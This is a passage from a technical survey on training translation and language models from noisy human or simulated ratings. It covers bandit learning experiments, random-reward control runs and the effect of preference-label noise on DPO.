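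Unlike all of these models of bias, which preserve the order of texts, a preference for length can change that order, and it affects both methods. When comparing summaries, a rater who adds 0.012 for each extra word will tend to choose the 23-word summary over the better 20-word one, and a reward model fitted to those choices will peak at the same wrong length.

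## Simulated raters in machine translation

The derivations distinguish rating errors that slow learning from errors that misdirect it, but they don't show how large the loss is for a real translation system. Nguyen and colleagues measured that loss by simulation. They scored each translation with sentence-level BLEU, distorted the score with a known formula, trained the system on the distorted score and tracked the undistorted one. BLEU stood in for true quality, so they could compare every distorted run with a run on perfect ratings.

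### How NED-A2C learns

The algorithm combines a neural encoder-decoder, the standard translation network of the time, with the advantage actor-critic method. The actor is the policy. The advantage is the difference between a translation's rating and the critic's prediction of that rating.

Before any ratings arrive, the researchers train the policy on ordinary sentence pairs. They then have it translate the same sentences, score the results, and train the critic to predict the scores. Each round of bandit learning has five steps:

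1. The policy samples a translation word by word.
2. The simulated rater returns one score, $R$.
3. The critic predicts the final score from every prefix of the translation, starting with the empty one.
4. The program changes the probability of each word in proportion to $R$ minus the prediction for the prefix just before it.
5. The program moves all the critic's predictions for this translation towards $R$.

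With $\omega$ for the critic's parameters, the two updates follow the directions

$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} \big(R(\hat y) - V_\omega(\hat y_{<t}, x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\hat y_t \mid \hat y_{<t}, x)$$

for the policy and

$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} \big(R(\hat y) - V_\omega(\hat y_{<t}, x)\big)\,\nabla_\omega V_\omega(\hat y_{<t}, x)$$

for the critic. One sampled translation and one score serve for both, and the program combines the updates in batches of 64 sentences.

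In the thunderstorm translation, which was rated 0.7, the critic predicted 0.8 just before "main", so that word's multiplier was −0.1. If the critic's prediction falls to 0.65 once "main" is in the sentence, the next word, "city", gets a multiplier of +0.05. Training then makes "main" less likely without also penalizing "city", even though the rater gave only one number for the whole sentence.

Other critics make a separate prediction for each word that could come next. This kind failed where the critic of prefixes worked, probably in part because it has to make so many predictions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and an average sentence of 18 words, it makes 900,000 predictions per sentence, and a rating provides direct evidence about only 18 of them. A critic of prefixes makes 18 predictions per sentence, and the rating provides evidence about all of them.

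Errors in the two critics also affect training differently. The predictions of a critic that scores word choices normally replace the rating in the policy's update, so a word that the critic overrates becomes more probable even if raters dislike the result. A critic that scores prefixes supplies only a baseline, so its errors make the updates noisier without changing their average direction.

### Building a rater from human data

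The simulated rater has three settings, one for each imperfection. Here $s$ is a translation's true score, from 0 to 1, except that $\sigma$ uses a hundred-point scale.

| Distortion | Score that the learner receives | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | $\text{round}(gs)/g$ | $g$ from 1 to 10 |
| Variance | a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $s$ and variance $\lambda\,\sigma(s)^2$ | $\lambda$ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 |
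| Skew | $s^\rho$ | $\rho$ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.67, 1, 1.5, 2, 4 |

Only the variance setting comes from measurements of people, the crowdworkers' ratings of 7,200 sentences. The workers were non-experts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who saw a reference sentence and one machine translation and rated how adequate the translation was. Nguyen and colleagues treated the average rating of each sentence as its true score, looked at how far individual ratings strayed from it, and fitted one straight line to each half of the scale:

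$$\sigma(s) = \begin{cases} 0.64\,s - 0.02 & \text{if } s < 50 \\ 67 - 0.67\,s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The standard deviation is therefore about 6 points for a translation that averages 10 and about 7 for one that averages 90. For a translation that averages 50, it reaches 32 points by the lower line and 33.5 by the upper one. Under the model, roughly two in three ratings of that translation fall between 18 and 82, so a single rating is a poor estimate of its average.

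The setting $\lambda$ multiplies the variance, so $\lambda = 1$ reproduces the crowd's noise and $\lambda = 5$ gives a standard deviation of about 72 points at mid-scale. Real ratings on a hundred-point scale with an average of 50 can have a standard deviation of at most 50 points, which happens when half the raters give 0 and half give 100. The highest noise setting is therefore best read as a stress test. Even at $\lambda = 1$, about 12% of the simulated ratings for a middling translation fall outside the scale unless the program cuts them off, because a normal distribution has no end points.

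The spread at $\lambda = 1$ also depends on how the ratings were collected. They come from a line of work that lets each worker develop their own way of assessing translations, as Graham, Baldwin and colleagues describe it in *Can machine translation systems be evaluated by the crowd alone* (2017). Different habits widen the spread, and so does carelessness. *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013) found that quality control raised workers' agreement with themselves by up to 0.101, and with each other by up to 0.144, on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But disagreement about single sentences was a familiar problem, and *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics* (Graham, Mathur and Baldwin, 2015) lists it first among the obstacles to testing automatic scores on single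 sentences.

### What perfect ratings achieve

The researchers used transcripts of TED talks, translated from German and from Chinese into English. They pre-trained on 186,000 German and 190,000 Chinese sentence pairs, then ran bandit learning on 167,000 German and 165,000 Chinese sentences. In the standard run, the policy went through these sentences once and got one score for one translation of each. Because both the sampling and the simulated ratings are random, they repeated every experiment five times and reported averages.

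They measured improvement in two ways. *Per-sentence BLEU* is the average score of the translations that the policy samples during bandit learning, so it reflects the quality users would see while the system learns from their ratings. *Held-out BLEU* is computed over a separate test set as a whole, with the policy picking the most probable word at each step instead of sampling. Absolute scores on the two measures aren't comparable.

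The table compares a pass of bandit learning with a pass of ordinary training on the reference translations of the same sentences. A weak start means one pass of pre-training, and a full start means training until the policy stopped improving, after about ten passes.

| Language and start | Per-sentence BLEU at start | Gain from references | Gain from scores | Held-out BLEU at start | Gain from references | Gain from scores |
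|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, full | 38.26 | 0.07 | 2.82 | 24.94 | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Chinese, full | 32.79 | 0.36 | 1.08 | 13.73 | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| German, weak | 19.15 | 2.94 | 7.07 | 19.63 | 3.94 | 1.61 |
| Chinese, weak | 14.77 | 1.11 | 3.60 | 9.34 | 2.31 | 0.92 |

Training on scores gave higher per-sentence BLEU than training on references in all four rows, but training on references gave higher held-out BLEU in three of them. The difference is clearest for the weak German system, where training on scores raised per-sentence BLEU by 7.07 points but held-out BLEU by only 1.61, and training on references raised held-out BLEU much more.

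Part of the gain is unsurprising, because bandit learning trains directly on sentence-level BLEU and ordinary training doesn't. Sampling also contributes, because a weakly trained policy spreads its probability over many poor translations. Its samples improve as soon as its distribution becomes more peaked, even if its most probable translation stays the same. Control runs with constant rewards can test how much of the gain comes from this sharpening.

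Training on references produced almost no gain in the first row. Over 95% of the sentences in the bandit set had already appeared in pre-training, so the model had trained on nearly all of those references about ten times, and another pass was unlikely to help much. This explanation is simpler than Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that the fully trained models had reached their capacity. Because of this overlap, the comparison provides little evidence about references for sentences the model has never seen.

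### What distorted ratings achieve

**Granularity.** Using a rating scale with six or more values did not reduce the gain in per-sentence BLEU. Below six, the gain shrank with each value removed, but even with two values the systems improved by at least a point. Taken literally, that would mean a two-value scale lost almost nothing for Chinese, where the gain with perfect scores was only 1.08 points.

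The rounding error of any one translation is fixed, but the policy learns from more than 160,000 different sentences whose rounding errors point in different directions, so together the errors act much like random noise. With six values, the steps are 0.2 apart, and evenly spread errors have a standard deviation of $0.2/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.06. Their variance is about 6% of the human variance for a translation with a score of 0.38, the German average at the start. With two values, the standard deviation is 0.29, and the variance is about 1.4 times the human variance. This estimate matches the broad pattern in the results, but it also implies that a four-value scale would be harmless, which the experiments contradict. Most sentence-level BLEU scores lie near the bottom of the scale, so the upper values are rarely used and a scale is coarser in practice than its number of values suggests.

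The result is convenient for anyone designing a rating form, since very fine scales, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, can demotivate raters without improving their ratings. But a five-star scale has one value fewer than the level found harmless, and human ratings of real translations may fall at the top of the scale more often than BLEU scores do.

Noise with 20% of the variance of human ratings did no measurable harm. At the full human level, the systems lost about 30% of their gain in per-sentence BLEU, or roughly 0.85 points for German and 0.3 for Chinese. The loss grew quickly as the variance rose further, although the systems still improved on their starting point.

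Most settings that skewed ratings to be harsh or lenient preserved at least 90% of the gain. The most lenient rater ($\rho = 0.25$) reduced the gain by 7% on German and not at all on Chinese. Only the harshest rater ($\rho = 4$) caused serious losses, which reached 35% on Chinese. In theory, harsh ratings should hurt a weaker system more, and the Chinese system was the weaker one. At its average starting score of 0.33, raising scores to the fourth power shrinks small differences in quality to about 14% of their size, compared with 22% at the German average of 0.38.

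Shrinking the signal to a fifth did less harm than one might expect, probably in part because of the optimiser. Nguyen and colleagues used Adam, which divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent updates, so if a rater's skew shrinks all the updates evenly, Adam restores them. Adam does not correct uneven shrinking, in which bad translations lose more of their signal than good ones. Random noise, by contrast, makes the typical update larger, so Adam divides by a larger number and the useful part of each step gets smaller.

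Held-out BLEU followed a similar pattern. The systems coped with most distortions, and did badly with very coarse, very harsh or very noisy scores.

### Five ratings instead of one

Averaging five independent ratings per translation reduces the human variance to 20%, the level that did no harm. One pass over the German sentences would then require 835,000 ratings instead of 167,000, and the extra 668,000 would recover about 0.85 BLEU points. For Chinese, 660,000 extra ratings would recover about 0.3 points.

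The same ratings could instead cover five different translations of each sentence, with one rating each. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with perfect scores, making five passes over the data. The gain in per-sentence BLEU rose from 2.82 to 6.73 points for German and from 1.08 to 4.56 for Chinese. If human noise also cut these larger gains by 30%, about 4.7 and 3.2 points would remain, far more than averaging could achieve in a single pass. Nobody ran five noisy passes, so the 30% is an assumption. But noise would have to remove 58% of the German gain, or 76% of the Chinese one, before averaging became the better use of the ratings. This agrees with the theoretical advice to use ratings on new texts.

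### Whether variance really does the most harm

The experiments show that ordinary human disagreement reduces the gain from training more than a six-value scale or moderate, uniform skew does. They don't support the broader conclusion of Nguyen and colleagues that variance is more harmful than coarse scores or skew, because the three settings have no common unit. The variance setting $\lambda = 1$ describes a measured crowd, but no one fitted the skew setting $\rho$ to real raters. The harshest rater reduced the Chinese gain by 35%, slightly more than human-level variance did. With two-value scores, the reported remaining gain of "at least a point" means that German could have lost up to 65% of its gain. The steepest losses from variance came at settings that no crowd could reach.

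Each skewed run used the same $\rho$ for every rating, as if one person had rated everything. But the paper describes non-expert raters as either harsh or encouraging, and when such raters share the work, their different skews add variance to the ratings. If half the raters have $\rho = 2$, half have $\rho = 0.5$, and all are perfectly consistent, they give a translation worth 0.38 either 0.14 or 0.62. The average is still 0.38, and the standard deviation is 0.24, the same as the fitted model gives for that score.

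Some of the "noise" in the 7,200 sentences may be stable differences between raters. If so, an operator who knows which ratings came from the same person can reduce it without collecting more ratings, by rescaling each person's ratings to a common average and spread. Rescaling can't help with raters who leave one rating each, or with people who change their minds from one day to the next.

The simulated noise also doesn't depend on the input, although real raters may disagree more about long sentences or talks on unfamiliar subjects. This makes the 30% figure less certain but doesn't undermine the general result.

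The absence of systematic bias is a more serious limitation, because averaging ratings doesn't remove such bias and the simulation can't show whether it matters more than variance. The simulation also couldn't reveal BLEU's bias against good paraphrases, because BLEU was used both to produce the ratings and to evaluate the results.

The overlap with pre-training also limits the conclusion. For nearly every sentence, the policy had already learned a good translation and only needed to shift probability towards it. On unfamiliar text, it has to find good translations first, with lower scores and a less reliable critic to learn from, so the loss from noise might exceed 30%. Each run also had only one distortion, so the experiments did not test the combined effect of a coarse scale, noise and skew.

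### The WMT 2017 shared task

A competition in the same year tested bandit learning on text that the systems had never seen. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (2017), by Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, describes the competition, which Amazon and Heidelberg University organised for the Second Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Participants trained a German-to-English system mostly on news, parliamentary debates and web text, then had to adapt it to Amazon product descriptions.

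An online service sent out 1,297,974 German sentences one at a time. A system had to return its translation before it could receive the next sentence, and it got one score for each translation. The score was a smoothed sentence-level BLEU score, computed against one hidden reference, although WMT (2017) had announced that feedback would come from a combination of several quality models.

These scores contained no random noise, but unlike those in Nguyen and colleagues' simulation, they had an error tied to the particular text. The references were product descriptions that editors had revised for shoppers by correcting typing errors, dropping details and rephrasing sentences. For about half of the data, the organisers also reversed the direction, so that the English original served as the reference for its own German translation. One German phrase means "for strong, shiny nails", but its reference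 reads "great for strengthen your nails and enhance shine", so a faithful translation scores badly.

Wisniewski (2017) gives a worse case in *LIMSI Submission for WMT'17 Shared Task on Bandit Learning*. The system from LIMSI, a French laboratory, translated "einfach genial und absolut cool!" as "simply brilliant and totally cool!", which is excellent but scored 0.009. A product code that needed no translation scored 1.0 when the system copied it unchanged.

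The organisers added up each system's scores over the whole sequence. Dividing by the number of sentences gives the average.

| System | Learns from the scores | Total reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the German source | no | 64,482 | 0.050 |
| Statistical, static | no | 229,622 | 0.177 |
| Statistical, best bandit run | yes | 225,535 | 0.174 |
| Neural, static | no | 222,066 | 0.171 |
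| Neural, bandit | yes | 237,663 | 0.183 |
| Neural, bandit with running-average baseline | yes | 212,703 | 0.164 |
| Maryland, domain adaptation | no | 248,333 | 0.191 |
| Neural, trained on the references | no | 780,580 | 0.601 |

The neural bandit learner beat the static system it started from by 7%, or 1.2 BLEU points per sentence. That is a modest gain for 1.3 million scores, but it probably understates what the system had learned by the end, because the total includes the early sentences and the points lost to exploring. The gain also looks smaller than it is next to the last row, because that system had trained on the references for the product descriptions themselves. Its score partly reflects memorization, and a learner without those references could not be expected to come near it.

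Learning from the scores often made the systems worse. All three statistical bandit learners performed worse than the static statistical system. Subtracting a running average from the scores left the neural learner worse than when it started, although the same technique had added about one BLEU point in earlier simulations by Kreutzer and colleagues.

Of the systems that finished without access to the references, the best used no scores at all. In *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task* (2017), Sharaf, Feng and colleagues explain the University of Maryland's method, which was to choose better training data. They collected German product descriptions from the service and trained one language model on them and another on the general text. A language model estimates how probable a sentence is. For each sentence $s$ in the general training data, they computed

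$$H_I(s) - H_O(s)$$

where $H_I$ is the average improbability per word under the product model and $H_O$ the same under the general one. Sentences with the lowest values resemble product descriptions most, and the team trained its translation system on those alone. With the best 30% of the data, the average score on the main sequence rose from 18.65 to 20.13 on the hundred-point scale.

The Maryland entry randomly mixed six systems, whose individual averages ranged from 18.07 to 20.13. The best system would have collected about 261,000 points if it had been used throughout and kept its average, so the table understates the lead of domain adaptation. However, domain adaptation requires text from the new domain before translation begins. Many operators have such text, but it was not available to the pure bandit learners.

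Sharaf, Nguyen, Daumé and colleagues also trained their adapted system with the actor-critic method. They first pre-trained the critic on 320,000 scored translations from the practice service. Bandit learning then lowered quality by about 3 BLEU points, because the policy had to sample translations instead of giving its best one. The system made up the loss after about 40,000 sentences. It may have recovered faster than it would on new text, because the critic had already trained on scores from the same practice data.

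Exploration alone doesn't explain why the bandit learners failed to pull ahead. If the 3-point loss shrank steadily to zero over 40,000 sentences, it would reduce total reward by about 600, or 0.25% of the Maryland entry's total. A later improvement of just 0.05 BLEU points would make up for that over the rest of the sequence. It is unclear whether the Maryland learner would have improved that much, because a programming error sent some sentences in the wrong order and left its official run incomplete. In the organisers' plots, a Maryland reinforcement learning system came close to the adapted one but had no decisive lead.

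Wisniewski tried the other route, a model that predicts the score of a translation. It was a linear formula over 32 features, and the program updated it after every score. A second algorithm, UCB1, chose for each sentence between the original system and one guided by the predictions. It picks the system $j$ with the highest value of

$$\bar x_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log t}{n_j}}$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the system's average score so far, $n_j$ the number of times UCB1 has chosen it, and $t$ the number of rounds. The square root is a bonus for systems with few trials, so UCB1 never gives up on either one completely.

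On the practice data, the original system alone scored 6,970 points and the combination scored 6,534. UCB1 chose the adapted system for 9% of the sentences. If those sentences were typical, the adapted system's translations averaged less than 0.06, compared with 0.17 for the original system's. Copying the German would have scored about as well as the adapted system. Discarding scores below 0.1 as unreliable recovered only a little of the loss.

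The predictions had a mean squared error of about 0.06, or a typical error of 0.24, which is larger than the average score. Wisniewski names this as one possible cause, along with too little exploration and a model too simple to capture the new domain. The strange references may also have contributed, because the features that describe a good translation can't predict its score when the reference has a different meaning.

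The organisers had also hidden the same 4,000 test sentences at twelve points in the sequence. On these, the neural bandit learner caught up with the static systems in sentence-level BLEU. Most of the learning in the task took place within the first 100,000 sentences. But the static systems stayed ahead on corpus BLEU, which treats the 4,000 sentences as one text, and some systems' corpus scores fell while their sentence-level scores were still rising. Sokolov and colleagues argue that online learners should be judged by the sentence-level score because they train on it. This is a fair test of the algorithms, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants better translations, since Nguyen and colleagues regard corpus BLEU as closer to human judgment.

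## Control runs with constant and random rewards

A translation system that improves while training on noisy ratings hasn't necessarily learned from them. Its samples also improve when it puts more probability on outputs that were already likely, which can happen without any useful feedback. Researchers can check for this by repeating the run with constant or random rewards, which are unrelated to the quality of the text. Any gain in this control run must come from something other than feedback on quality.

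The simplest control gives every output the same reward $k$. Since $d(\hat y)$ averages to zero over samples from the policy, the expected update is $k\,\mathbb{E}[d(\hat y)] = 0$. If the system still improves, the cause may be the randomness of individual updates, the choice of when to stop training, or how the researchers measure quality.

### How a constant reward sharpens a policy

An update that is zero on average can still be large every time. Suppose again that "capital" (probability 0.50), "main" (0.30) and "city" (0.20) can follow "Heavy thunderstorm over the". Every word gets a reward of 1, the step size is 1, and there is no baseline. The new probabilities depend on which word the policy happens to sample:

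| Sampled word | How often | New "capital" | New "main" | New "city" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 50% | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| main | 30% | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| city | 20% | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

Averaged over the three cases, the raw scores don't change. But the sampled word always gains, and the highest probability of any word rises from 0.50 to an average of 0.60. In four rounds out of five, the policy samples "capital" or "main", and their combined probability rises from 0.80 to about 0.86. When it samples the third word instead, that combined probability falls to 0.54. Most contexts come up only a few times while a translation network trains, so in most of them the likely words gain and the rare large loss never happens.

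Halving the step size cuts this average sharpening to about a quarter, but only halves the effect of a real signal. A baseline of 1 removes the sharpening because every multiplier is then zero.

### The evidence that rewards hardly mattered

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, simulated the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of 30,715, using starting probabilities from a real translation network. After one update with a constant reward, the average entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability, fell from 2.9 to 2.85. Updates were far more likely to raise than lower the combined probability of the ten most probable words.

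Choshen and colleagues then ran the simulation with an informative reward, which was 2 for the correct word, 1 for the ten words that were initially most probable, and 0 for the rest. The correct word became the most probable one within 100,000 updates only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates. This resembles the trap of mediocre outputs that Shang and colleagues later analysed. The missing baseline makes the problem worse, and Choshen and colleagues note that their simulations converged faster when they centred the rewards on zero.

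In a full German-to-English system, training with a BLEU-based reward raised the test score from 30.31 to 30.73, while training with a constant reward of 1 raised it to 30.72. The information in the BLEU-based reward therefore accounted for about 0.01 of the 0.42 points gained. Word rankings also changed similarly in the two runs.

There was so little to gain because the network already ranked the correct word first in about two thirds of contexts. In about half of the rest, it ranked the correct word fourth or lower, where the simulation suggests that training can't reach it. After training, more correct words ranked first and fewer ranked second, but little else had changed among the top ten.

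Sharpening doesn't fully explain the gain from a constant reward. If every distribution became more peaked but the words kept the same ranking, a system that always picks the most probable word would produce the same translations. Either some words must have changed rank, or the search for a good whole sentence must have benefited from the new probabilities. Choshen and colleagues nevertheless believe that the improvements in their translation system came from artefacts such as sharpening, not from the reward.

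### The reply from domain adaptation

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether the result holds when the system has something new to learn. They trained one system on general text and another on TED talks, then trained both on the TED talks by reinforcement learning, again using BLEU scores as rewards. The table gives test scores.

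| Training on TED talks | System from general text | System from TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.35 | 34.12 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 | 34.13 |
| BLEU reward | 22.62 | 34.24 |
| BLEU reward minus running average | 24.53 | 34.40 |
| Five scored translations per sentence | 27.08 | 34.68 |
| Reference translations | 29.38 | – |

For the system trained on general text, the BLEU reward added 2.3 points. The constant reward made translations worse at the normal learning rate and added an average of 0.09 points at a tenth of that rate. Training the system on its own translations without any reward added only 0.1 points, so seeing the new German sentences was not enough to produce the 2.3-point gain.

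The constant reward sharpened the policy, raising the average probability of the most likely word by 0.52, compared with 0.40 for the BLEU reward. But it lowered the average probability of the *correct* word by 0.12, while the BLEU reward raised it by 0.10. This is the clearest evidence that sharpening a policy is not the same as improving it, since a policy can become much more certain while being wrong more often on unfamiliar text.

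The constant-reward run is a fair control only for the plain BLEU reward. The run that subtracted a running average from the reward had no matching control, because a constant minus its own average is zero. A matching control would use random rewards, or real scores shuffled between sentences, which keep the spread of the ratings but remove their connection to the text. Researchers at eBay used shuffled user ratings as such a control.

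The main difference from the earlier study is how much the model had left to learn. Choshen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the same data they had used for pre-training, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found only small gains when they did this with TED talks. However, the results still differ in that case, since a constant reward gained 0.41 points in one study and 0.01 in the other.

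The learning rate may explain part of the gap, since sharpening depends strongly on it. Choshen and colleagues list a rate of 0.005 and Kiegeland and Kreutzer a rate of 0.00001, but the former also used a warm-up and decay schedule, so the effective rates are hard to compare. The feedback also differed. Choshen and colleagues estimated a separate reward for each word by completing the sentence 20 times and averaging the BLEU scores, which gives much more information than one rating per text. Adding a baseline stopped learning in Choshen and colleagues' translation system but added almost two points in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's domain adaptation, and neither paper fully explains why.

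### Random rewards in large language models

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) returned to the same question in *Spurious Rewards* and reported much larger numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model built for mathematics, with GRPO, and replaced the usual check against the correct answer with progressively worse rewards. All rewards were 0 or 1. Before this training, the model correctly answered 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

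| Reward | A response gets 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | it matches the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the commonest of 64 answers by the original model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | it matches a common but wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts an answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

A coin-flip reward is a yes/no rating in which each yes and each no is flipped with probability 50%, so $c = 0$. The policy trained on it made almost three quarters of the gain that correct answers produced, although in theory it should have learned nothing.

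The gains depended heavily on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved whether it was rewarded for correct or incorrect answers. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Spurious rewards mostly failed to improve Llama models or made them worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to what they call *code reasoning*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and it got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in 95.6% of its answers. If its accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points without any training. By contrast, a version of OLMo2-7B that had already been trained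 on example answers used code 98% of the time but did worse with it than without it, so it had no helpful coding habit to benefit from.

### Why random rewards could have an effect

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a constant reward has no effect. Shao and colleagues confirmed this by setting the chance of a reward to zero. But even a chance of 0.001 eventually produced a large gain. Each training step covers 1,024 responses, so on average about one gets a reward. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in that response's group of 16, which is small, so the response gets a multiplier of almost 4.

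Random multipliers still average zero, so they can't by themselves push the policy in a consistent direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the direction to *clipping*. GRPO samples a batch of responses and then updates the policy several times on parts of that batch. Clipping keeps the policy close to the one that produced the responses by ignoring any update that would move a word's probability further from its old value once it is already more than 20% away.

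For a word with an old probability of 0.02, the upper limit is 0.024. Above that, responses that happen to get a high reward can't raise the word's probability further, but those that get a low reward can still lower it. For a word with an old probability of 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never applies. The policy therefore moves towards the words it was already likely to write.

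With clipping, random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points. Shao and colleagues then removed the effect of clipping in three ways and found no reliable gain over 650 steps. Two of those methods also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which weakens the comparison. When they removed clipping from the loss itself, some runs improved and others got worse, with only the random seed differing between them. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but the February 2026 revision gives clipping as the main explanation.

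Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive limits on the size of the clipping effect and argue that it is too small to be a useful learning signal. They say clipping does make the policy more certain, but greater certainty doesn't by itself improve accuracy, as the constant-reward translation runs also showed. They cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who attribute the reported gains to features of the algorithm and the evaluation and found that random rewards can make reasoning worse.

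The evaluation is questionable because Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same group, reports that a meaningless prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points. If changing the prompt can raise the score almost as much as training with random rewards, the starting score of 49.4% understates what the model could already do.

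Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this with newly generated arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards produced steady gains. Results from Shao and colleagues fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, a competition set written after the models' training data ended, rewards not based on correct answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates layers of the network through which spurious rewards activate memorised answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so its selection of questions assumes part of the conclusion.

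Memorised test answers can't explain all the gains, because Chen and colleagues report similar ones on Llama and QwQ models. Llama is the stronger counterexample, since QwQ comes from the developer of Qwen. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also complicates the division by model family. It found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, and it links the effect to how well a model already fits the task.

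Chen and colleagues' own explanation depends on which responses happen to receive rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested two OLMo-2 checkpoints from different points in training on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. The results still differed, so which responses were rewarded can't be the whole cause. One checkpoint also improved little when its prompts contained only random tokens, with nothing to indicate a task. The mechanism remains unsettled, but in most of these explanations, random rewards bring out something the model had already learned.

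### What a study of noisy ratings needs

A noisy run that keeps most of the gain from clean ratings may look robust only because the gain never depended on the ratings. The relevant fraction is

$$\frac{G_{\text{noisy}} - G_{\text{control}}}{G_{\text{clean}} - G_{\text{control}}}$$

where each $G$ is a gain over the starting model. Suppose someone trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B on noisy rewards and gains 25 points. That is 86% of the gain from correct answers. But random rewards gained 21.4, so the noisy run kept only 3.6 of the 7.7 points that depended on the reward, or 47%.

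This fraction is approximate because the two kinds of gain don't simply add together. When Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, the model first used code reasoning more often, then less often as it got better at reasoning in words. Code reasoning produced much of the gain from random rewards, but it was therefore not a fixed part of the gain from correct ones. If the control gains nearly as much as the clean run, the fraction also becomes too unstable to use, and the study needs a different model or task.

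The control has to match the algorithm. A method with a baseline needs random or shuffled rewards, because the baseline would soon cancel out a constant one. Nguyen and colleagues use a critic as the baseline, so their simulation would need a control run with shuffled scores. They report no such run, so part of the 70% of the gain that remained under human-level noise may have had nothing to do with the ratings.

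Researchers also need to run the control with several random seeds, since a single run's score can rise or fall by chance. They need to tune the control's learning rate as carefully as the main run's. They should give the starting model a good prompt, test on material it can't have seen, and include a model from another family. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends diverse models and spurious-reward baselines.

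If a policy trained on human ratings outperforms one trained on random rewards, the ratings had an effect, but the policy may have learned only that raters prefer long answers. The format reward in the Qwen experiments suggests a control for this, because it follows a consistent rule that ignores whether the answer is right. A study of human ratings could reward another policy for length alone and compare it with the policy trained on ratings, using a measure of quality that doesn't favour long texts.

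## Noise injected into the training of large language models

To find out how much of the feedback can be wrong before training on it has no effect, researchers deliberately corrupt a known share of it and evaluate the trained model. Most such experiments on large language models corrupt comparisons between two responses or automatic right-or-wrong rewards, not scores on a scale.

Part of the evidence applies to whole-output ratings. Flipping a right-or-wrong reward is the same as flipping a thumbs up or down. Noise in scores can also flip comparisons when training uses only the order of the scores. Suppose two responses have true qualities of 0.7 and 0.5, and each gets one rating with a standard deviation of 0.2. The worse response then gets the higher rating about 24% of the time, or about 36% if its true quality is 0.6. But a comparison has no scale, so these experiments provide no evidence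 about coarse, harsh or lenient ratings.

### Random flips in comparisons

Most of the experiments use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, DPO computes a margin

$$\Delta = \beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

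and minimises $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. Here $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to it. The margin grows as training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The policy learns from a fixed set of pairs and writes nothing new during training, so DPO is not bandit learning. Researchers usually measure success by the *win rate*, the share of prompts for which a judge prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's.

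Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early systematic test in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained T5-Large (770 million parameters) to summarise Reddit posts and to act as a helpful assistant. They treated a much larger reward model as a perfect judge, using it to supply the correct labels and calculate the win rates.

The labels were corrupted in three ways. *Random noise* flips every label with the same probability. *Stochastic noise* picks the better response with probability $\sigma((r_w - r_l)/\gamma)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the true scores of the better and worse responses, so labels flip more often when the scores are close or $\gamma$ is large. *Gaussian noise* adds a separate random error to each response's score before comparing the two, which resembles people rating each response alone.

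At equal flip rates, the three kinds of noise did about the same harm. Below a flip rate of 30%, adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The 30-point loss highlighted in the paper's abstract applies only to labels that are already close to random.

This accelerating loss fits the theory of flipped ratings, in which the number of labels needed for the same accuracy is proportional to $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the flip rate. Going from 0% to 10% flips raises that number by a factor of about 1.6, while going from 30% to 40% quadruples it.

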